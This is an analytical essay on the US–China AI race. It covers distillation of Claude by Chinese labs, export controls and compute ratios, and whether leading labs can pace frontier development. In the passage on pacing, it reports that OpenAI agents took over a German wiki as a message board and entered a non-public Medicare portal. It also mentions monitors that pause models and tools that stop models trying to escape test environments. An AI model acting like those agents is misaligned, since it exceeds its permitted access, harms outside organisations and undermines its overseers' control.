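Distillation is the most disputed explanation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that in July, after the launch of K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

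These numbers show that the practice was done on a large scale, but they are weak evidence of how much it helped. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, yet its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May. DeepSeek may have used other American models, or accounts that Anthropic never found, or it may have needed less help.

Some people in China think distillation matters a great deal. Anthropic quotes a state-owned outlet that called it the "back door" the country's labs depend on, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who said it lets them avoid investing in their own data. Anthropic chose these quotations to support its case for a crackdown, though the speakers had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

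The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor results in hacking support the accusation. A plausible reason is that American labs block many dangerous requests, so a company copying their models would learn much more about ordinary coding than about attacks. But K3.1 Pro made large gains in cybersecurity within three months, with the score on one test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, rising from 58% to 95%. These results could mean that Moonshot found a way round the blocks, or just that it hadn't worked much on this skill before.

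The November delays look like better evidence, since they came after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their blocks on distillation. But the US government restricted Chinese labs' use of overseas data centres at about the same time, and nobody can yet separate the two effects.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own compute, talent and data and what comes from the United States. Distillation is only one item on the American side. The others include smuggled chips, espionage, training exercises bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and because labs could do something about it. "Plausibly" is about as far as the evidence goes. Distillation cannot easily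 explain why K3.1 Pro beat both leading American models on Moonshot's extended coding test, but it could explain a good part of how Moonshot got close.

### Whether recursive self-improvement lengthens a lead

AI that speeds up AI research does not by itself lengthen the leader's lead. Suppose the speed at which a lab improves depends only on how good its current AI is. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader at the same speed, so a seven-month lag remains seven months however fast both labs are improving.

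The lag itself grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same stage, most obviously more compute. In Gan's model, racing labs need 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If a shortage of chips made the follower half as fast, it would need 36 months, and a seven-month lag would grow to 25. If the leader got through the same stage in only 4 months, the follower would take 8, and the lag would grow to 11. A faster acceleration can therefore add fewer months to a lead, even though each month matters more.

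Anthropic expects the compute advantage to compound in this way. Customers could be another lasting advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area that closed labs could dominate, and suggests they might train their models directly on user feedback. A company that releases its weights for others to run gets much less of this feedback.

However, a follower can use the leader's AI to help it keep up. Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their own research. If so, some of the leader's acceleration also goes to its rivals. Even a lab cut off from American models could use Chinese ones that are only a few months older.

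Some evidence suggests that followers are improving faster than leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task that models can complete to estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Anthropic gives a doubling time of four months for the leading models. At that rate open models would hardly gain at all, so the 11-month forecast is too sensitive to this one input to be worth much.

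So far, no public model has pulled far ahead of its closest competitors. Kimi was only 95 days behind in July 2026 and 64 days behind in November, even though AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by May. This counts against the idea that automated coding alone quickly produces a wide lead, but one could still open up once AI can also choose experiments and interpret their results.

Such a breakaway might also be hard to see from outside. If a lab's best model is most valuable as a researcher, the lab has a reason to keep it for internal use, and rivals cannot distil or rent a model that the lab does not sell. OpenAI, for example, had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If labs keep their strongest models internal for longer, the real lead could grow while every public measure of it stays at three months.

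## Whether export controls can widen the lead

The United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, partly because of four years of export controls. Yet the best Chinese models are only about three months behind on public tests. Supporters of the controls blame loopholes and want to close them. Critics reply that Chinese labs would keep up anyway, and that the controls mostly push China to build its own chip industry.

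### How the controls work

AI labs need compute to train models, run the experiments that lead to better methods, and serve models to users. A lab that is short of chips has to cut back on at least one of these. The United States therefore restricts exports to China of both advanced chips and the machines that make them. If it restricted only chips, China could buy the machines and make its own chips.

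Chipmaking machines are probably harder to replace than the chips. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which Chan says raises the cost per chip and spoils many chips. According to Anthropic, China also cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

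Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American firms' output was probably about a hundred times larger.

### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The October 2022 rules banned sales of Nvidia's H100 to China but allowed a modified version, the H800. A year later the government banned the H800 too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits. The H20 is less efficient for training but good at running finished models. The Trump administration banned it in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May 2025 the administration also withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era rule meant to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted chips through other countries.

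By December 2025 the administration had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but it decided to license sales of the H200, which is one generation older, in return for a share of the revenue. Over the next six months the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's (Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026).

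Chips approved for export to China may not be delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

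By a rough calculation, delivering all 580,000 Nvidia chips under these licences would cut the American advantage in computing power from 9 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five largest American cloud companies hold at least 14 million H100 equivalents. If China has a ninth as much, it has about 1.6 million. The calculation assumes that all the Nvidia chips are H200s, which have about the same raw computing power as H100s.

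Congress is now close to taking some of these decisions away from the administration. Lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. The push gained strength in November from a scandal over an affair between Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills, which Faisal (2026) describes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

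- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese firms' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line. In negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing into a requirement for American permission.

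None of this was law on December 4, and the H200 would remain available case by case. The House had already passed a separate bill on remote access in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The defence bill is now the most likely way for a restriction on remote access to become law.

### Amodei's answer to DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. The company said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $6 million. Many people concluded that export controls were pointless if good AI was so cheap. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the controls had become even more important.

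The essay's main point is that companies spend their savings from efficiency gains on better models. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. An invention that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but a company with $10 million would still spend all of it and get a model that solves about 46%. A rival with $100 million that adopted the same invention would go from 60% to about 66% and stay 20 points ahead.

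Amodei also thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one should expect. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than American models from a year earlier, which would account for perhaps another twofold difference in training cost. So a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been "on trend".

DeepSeek was not especially short of chips either. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s), worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had only two to three times as many. He expected export controls to make the difference much larger in the next generation of data centres. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and that if China got them, there would be two AI superpowers. Otherwise, the United States and its allies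 would be the only ones with such AI, at least temporarily, and might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

The argument about savings is sound, but it shows only that the side with more compute stays ahead, not how long its lead is. If costs fall fourfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford today's best model in about 20 months.

Amodei also expected DeepSeek's success with R1 to be hard to repeat. Labs had only just begun to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach reasoning, so small sums still bought large gains. He thought this would change rapidly as everyone spent more. Nearly two years later, Chinese labs trail American labs by fewer months than they did with R1. Amodei could fairly reply that he was talking about well-enforced controls, which the United States has not had, but that makes his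 forecast hard to test.

### How large the compute gap is

The published ratios differ widely because they measure different things.

| American advantage | What the estimate compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei make, going by their product plans | Study cited by Anthropic |
| 11 to 1 | Compute available to the United States and to China's AI sector, if the US tightens its rules | Study cited by Anthropic |
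| 9 to 1 | AI compute of the two countries | Parrack |
| 3.5 to 1 | Compute of a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

The two highest ratios restate the estimate that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. They exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those from Huawei's Chinese competitors. Huawei accounted for about half of Chinese firms' AI chip sales in China in 2025, so counting all Chinese producers might double the 4%.

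The fall to 2% is also hard to reconcile with China's production target. Chan cites a plan to raise advanced chip production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. If Huawei's output grew fivefold and its share still halved, Nvidia's output would have to grow tenfold. The estimate therefore probably depends on China missing its target, which may well happen.

The country-level ratios come from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) and from the study behind the figure of 11 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a similar figure, 10 to 1, in November 2025 and described the advantage as growing. These ratios are much lower than 25 to 1, at least partly because China also uses many American chips. The ratios of 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 come from different studies, so the difference between them is not an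 estimate of how much tighter rules would raise the advantage.

### Smuggled chips

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. At the price Amodei gave for DeepSeek's chips, about $20,000 each, this one alleged scheme would have diverted at most 125,000 chips, two and a half times DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Huang acknowledged to the Senate on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

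Amodei anticipated this objection. He thought the controls were never designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and harder still to hide $100 billion. The Supermicro case does not refute this, though it comes somewhat close to his limit. If it involved 125,000 chips, that would be about 8% of the 1.6 million estimated above, and a dozen such schemes would roughly double China's supply.

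Better enforcement could help. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. The Chip Security Act would make some form of monitoring compulsory. Neither measure would recover the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

### Rented data centres

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access to them abroad. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres with chips they could not legally import (Anthropic).

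Renting chips in data centres may be the biggest loophole, because it gives Chinese companies access to large numbers of the newest chips without having to hide them. It should also be among the easiest to close, because a data centre is hard to conceal and its owner can cut off a tenant. The US government restricted this access in the autumn, and delays to several Chinese models followed.

Some proposals are much weaker than a ban. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). A company that makes money from Chinese customers has little reason to report them.

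The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that limits on foreign data centres would not do what their supporters claim. They would mostly hurt civilian companies, because no government would let its military send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. This is a good objection to a policy aimed at the Chinese army, but a weaker one if the aim is to widen the lead, because civilian companies build China's best models.

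### Doing more with fewer chips

Scarce compute gives Chinese labs a reason to find methods that use less of it, and Chan describes several. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the computation needed to relate each word to the rest of a long document. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, so the model takes less memory and runs faster, though some research finds that too much quantization makes it worse. American labs also use such methods, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

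Anthropic replies that searching for better methods also takes compute, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas and scale up the ones that work. Amodei also doubts that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since DeepSeek did not have far fewer chips than its competitors.

Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them, as Amodei expected them to do with DeepSeek's. A method that Chinese labs invent to cope with scarce chips can therefore end up helping both countries equally. This limits how far efficiency gains can offset the controls, although both countries reach any given level of AI sooner.

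### China's drive for its own chips

The most far-reaching objection to export controls is that they help China in the long run. Chan accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they may have sped up China's chip industry. Chinese leaders wanted a domestic industry long before 2022, but the American restrictions shocked them into trying to replace almost the whole supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese firms had 41% in 2025. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though it is probably years from commercial use.

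Huang has long made a similar argument against the controls. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), he has said that keeping Nvidia out of China would surrender the market to local products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. Nvidia would gain from selling there, but his argument could still be right.

Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main programmes to support the chip industry years before the controls, and would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips on Chinese AI "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts. Chhabra goes further, arguing that selling chips to China gives it time to fill the gaps in its own production.

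The market shares are weaker evidence than they look, because when a government bans the leading foreign product, local firms gain share even if their output hardly grows. The lead depends on output, and the two sides have similar views on that. Chan does not expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future, but thinks Huawei can compensate by linking many weaker chips together, though this uses more electricity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

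The case for export controls depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, China will probably still be short of chips, and its push for self-sufficiency will have come too late to matter. If it takes until the late 2030s, the controls may have helped to create a rival that no longer needs anything the United States could withhold. Controls on chipmaking machines delay China's self-sufficiency, which is one reason to think they are more valuable than controls on chips.

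### Why so much compute buys only a few months

Applying the earlier 14-month estimate to whole countries instead of single labs explains much of the puzzle. That estimate assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. CNAS, an American think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of about a thousand in five years, or four each year, which matches Amodei's guess. If a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's compute and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower can match the leader's current model after ln *R* / ln *g* years.

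| Compute ratio | Lag if the requirement falls threefold a year | Lag if it falls fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 14 months | 11 months |
| 9 to 1 | 24 months | 19 months |
| 11 to 1 | 26 months | 21 months |

Even an enormous advantage in compute therefore gives a lead of only about two years. These lags are close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, so its target is reasonable if compute determines who leads. But the measured lag is three to eight months, and the difference needs an explanation.

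Anthropic's explanation is that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation give Chinese labs more help than the compute ratios reflect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 1.7 to 1. To explain a lag that short at a ratio of 3.5 to 1, outside help would have to benefit a Chinese lab as much as doubling its compute. That is possible for companies that train their best models abroad, unless the 3.5 to 1 ratio already counts the chips they rent.

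Delay could be another part of the answer, because models released today depend on chips that labs bought some time ago, when the gap was smaller. If so, the lead should grow in 2027 even without new rules. But in January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek's disadvantage in chips at two to three times and was already predicting a much larger gap. Parrack's figure of 3.5 times is only a little higher, though the two figures may not cover the same labs.

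New methods also help labs that are behind. When labs first used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, a modest budget was enough to keep up. If someone finds another such method every year or two, labs with few chips will keep getting chances to catch up cheaply.

A lead measured in months may not capture all of the American advantage. Test scores compare the quality of each side's best model, not how many copies each side can run. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. This would be an economic and military advantage, but it would not give anyone extra time for safety work.

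Finally, compute may matter less than the calculation assumes, because ideas spread and Chinese researchers are very good. People who believe in fast catch-up would expect this. If they are right, closing the loopholes will barely change the lag, but if Anthropic is right, the lag should grow to a year or more. The November delays are the first sign in Anthropic's favour, though the crackdown on distillation may explain them. If the defence bill passes in December, its ban on Blackwell sales will last until at least the middle of 2028, which should be long enough to see whether the lag grows.

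## Whether a lead can be spent on caution without being lost

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its rival's pace. The gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so the rival draws level after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a six-month lead and a leader moving at half its rival's speed, that takes 12 months. (This is an invented illustration, not anyone's estimate.)

A share *d* of the rival's progress may depend on copying the leader. That share would slow down along with the leader, so the rival would catch up only after *L*/((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) months, which is 24 months if *d* is one half.

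If both sides started out at the same speed, the leader has by then delayed its own AI by *L*/(1 − *d*) months. That formula does not contain *s*, so slowing down more sharply uses up the lead sooner without increasing the total delay. The table shows the delay a leader can gain before its rival draws level.

| Lead | Rival copies nothing | Half its progress is copied | Three-quarters is copied |
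|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

People who disagree about whether the United States can slow down mostly disagree about *L*, *s* and *d*. The lead, *L*, is about three months on public tests, but the Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts it at six to nine months. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Estimates of *s* and *d* are much scarcer.

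They also disagree about what happens if the rival catches up. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who fears that a country that falls behind in AI could never catch up. During the Cold War, the United States could close a gap in missiles by building them faster. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a Chinese lead might keep growing. If Brose is right, a country might safely use part of its lead but should never risk all of it. Chinese labs have trailed for more than three years without falling out of reach, so what Brose fears has not happened to them so far. However, AI has only recently begun to do much of the research.

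### Slowing down with more compute

A leader may be moving faster than its rival, in which case halving its speed would leave it at more than half the rival's speed. Parrack uses this point to argue that the United States can adopt pacing without unacceptable harm to its national security. Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and examines only the effect on national security.

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but it cannot do research 3.5 times as fast because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that if both labs' models were equally good, its research would be about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The American lab could therefore let its lead shrink while it worked on safety and security, and then match the Chinese lab's research with at most 29% of its own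 compute. Or it could put twice as much compute into research as the Chinese lab does. By the same square-root rule, it would then do research about 1.4 times as fast and pull ahead, with at least 43% of its compute left for other work. In both cases *s* is at least 1, and the Chinese lab never overtakes.

If American labs really do research almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown, but it has held steady or narrowed. Parrack's condition that the models be equally good could explain this, since a lab that is behind can copy the leader. If the two sides now advance at the same speed, and a Chinese lab's own research would give it only 1/1.9, or 53%, of that speed, the other 47% must come from copying or other outside help. That would put *d* at about one half, as in the illustration. This is a rough inference from one uncertain number, and if 1.9 is too high, so is this estimate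 of *d*.

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. But by the earlier estimates, China has only about 1.6 million H100 equivalents in total, while Google alone has about 5 million. If China put half of its compute into a single research project, Google could match it with about 16% of its own. A lab with fewer chips than Google would need to use a larger share.

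Export controls might also fail during the slowdown, which would do more damage because the case depends on compute. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with it. If the United States also sold China a powerful chip then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about 2. If the ratio between the leading labs fell that far, the American lab's research would be only about 1.4 times as fast as its Chinese rival's, and halving that speed would put it well below the rival's.

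The United States could also misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. Parrack's figures suggest that the loss would be bearable at first. As long as the two countries' models stayed about equally good, the United States could use its ninefold advantage in AI workers to set several defenders against every attacker. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. That assumes a single American project, and the ratio would fall to 14 if four American labs each matched China's research compute. The extra compute would not help much if China's models became so much better that more copies of weaker models could not make up the difference.

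Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow a lab much, because rushing causes delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Over the summer, its agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A lab can therefore lose time by going too fast, though a slower lab might have had some of the same accidents. Pacing would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, Parrack thinks the lead is largely an illusion, since a rival could take much of it overnight.

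### Whether China would slow down too

Opponents of a slowdown often say both that China would overtake the United States and that Chinese labs advance by copying American models. *America First*, an essay from mid-2026, points out that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American development alone would slow both countries without a treaty.

The essay calls this speculation. Its evidence is mostly social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate of how much different factors contributed to Kimi K3. It acknowledges that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now rely on. It proposes that someone measure what share of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models, which would amount to measuring *d*.

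People who work on pacing have reached similar conclusions. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a slowdown by the United States alone would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. They think the United States could start with domestic rules and seek an international agreement later. tilmanr and Schaeffer likewise want forecasters to estimate what the gap would be if American labs slowed down, rather than how many months China is behind today.

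Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also borrow from China, and now build products on Chinese open models. But a company can build a good product on a Chinese model without helping any American lab advance the frontier, so this is weak evidence that the two sides depend on each other equally.

The dependence argument is a better reason to think a follower won't overtake the leader than to think it won't catch up. A lab can get just behind the leader by copying, but then it has nothing left to copy and needs its own research to go further. It may stay in second place if that research is slower than the leader's, but it may overtake the leader if it has good ideas it hadn't pursued because copying took less effort.

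Protecting American models can give the leader room to slow down, even though a rival that cannot copy them no longer slows when the leader does. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying and the leader blocks all of it, the rival immediately falls to half its old speed. The leader can then also go at half speed and keep its whole lead. However, no lab has yet shown that it can stop copying completely.

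*America First* also suggests that labs could slow public releases of new abilities while continuing to develop them internally. Rivals would then have less to distil, which would preserve the American lead. But this would do nothing about the danger that most worries people who want pacing, which is losing control of a model. That can happen with an unreleased model, as it did at OpenAI.

### What safety rules cost

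Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2025 the cost of complying with the main AI safety bills in the United States. The bills would require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already ran similar tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

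People at AI labs told Alexander that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested estimating it at about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he had heard campaigners would ask for next. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage over China to 9.8-fold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, that 2% would shorten the United States' lead by about a week.

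Alexander also considered a case in which his estimate was ten times too low and the government passed ten such rules. Training costs would then roughly double, which at the same rate would shorten the lead by seven or eight months. So rules could in principle lose the race, but the ones lawmakers were debating would not. Selling China advanced chips would do far more damage, and he found it odd that David Sacks opposed safety rules for the sake of the race while working to loosen chip controls.

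Some rules might even help the United States. Rules that make labs secure their data centres so that AI can't escape also keep out Chinese spies, and chip tracking makes smuggling harder.

All this is good evidence that the United States can require testing and disclosure without losing its lead, but such rules do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, much like the rules whose effect on the lead Alexander estimated. It would also bar companies for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. How much these last two provisions shortened the lead would depend on how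 strictly the government applied them.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) often criticizes Amodei but agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both want Congress to tighten chip controls at the same time.

### What the leading labs have given up

In the race model described earlier, a leader who is far enough ahead is more careful. Real labs have held back several times in 2026, though how much they gave up by doing so varied a good deal.

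Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April gave defenders time but cost the company sales. It probably did not reduce Anthropic's lead, because a company can keep using a model it does not sell, and rivals find such a model harder to distil.

OpenAI gave up more in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model.

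OpenAI has also made pauses easier to trigger. Fortune (2026) describes monitoring tools that alert OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically. Anthropic has built a tool that stops a model's task if the model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. These measures slow a lab only when something goes wrong.

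Anthropic's steps of November 30 came closest to deliberate pacing. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety and security projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model in research to improve future ones.

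Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have moved them.

The delay comes at a time of very fast progress. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", although the company had said only that it might do so imminently. A lab that has doubled its speed since late 2025 could slow down by half and still progress as fast as it did then.

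### How much time these steps gain

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model, which produced the figure, slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research, which probably explains most of the difference between the length of the delay and its effect. Its researchers can keep finding better methods with existing models and use them in the run that starts in January.

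The 14-day wait should do more, provided that Anthropic continues it. Lifland projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay grows because every new model has to wait. If the wait were the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

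Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, with the short wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement is little evidence that the model is right. They say the delays are modest because, while a new AI model waits, the lab keeps using its previous best one, which is only slightly worse.

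Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses simpler arithmetic and reaches a harsher conclusion. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add up to a 12-week delay, even if research stopped completely during each wait. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants the car to stop.

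A stronger measure would cap the compute that labs spend on making their models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by about a year. In their example, a lab spends 64% of its compute on such work before the cap. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, so the lab would not have to leave its chips idle.

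So far, the leading labs have given up very little of the American lead and gained very little time. They have shown that a company can delay a model by weeks and survive, but no leader has yet slowed down enough to lose ground to China.

### Rivals at home

If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI and Google DeepMind carry on, so the United States keeps nearly all of its lead over China and the world gains hardly any time. A six-week delay could halve a three-month lead that Anthropic held over an American competitor, and a wider national lead would not change that. Employees described this pressure in their July statement, which 1,386 of them had signed, according to its website.

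Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others follow. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. A race to the top may well work for publishing research or letting in evaluators, which require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to work for slowing down, since each competitor gains more by carrying on when the others stop. Amodei also accepts that the approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and that the standard it is aiming for is still far too low.

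One obstacle is that labs cannot check on one another, and Larsen and Dean want to remove it. Each company would log everything that runs on its chips, sort the work into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the share that goes to each. An independent auditor would verify these figures. A lab could then show that it was pacing its capabilities research. Sorting is the hard part, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research.

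Verification tells a lab whether its rivals are slowing down but does not make them do it. A government can. Lifland and colleagues think that Washington could order American companies to pace with almost no preparation, and they offer four ways to do it:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to stop improving frontier models, for example by using all of their compute to serve customers.
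- **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety work whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else.
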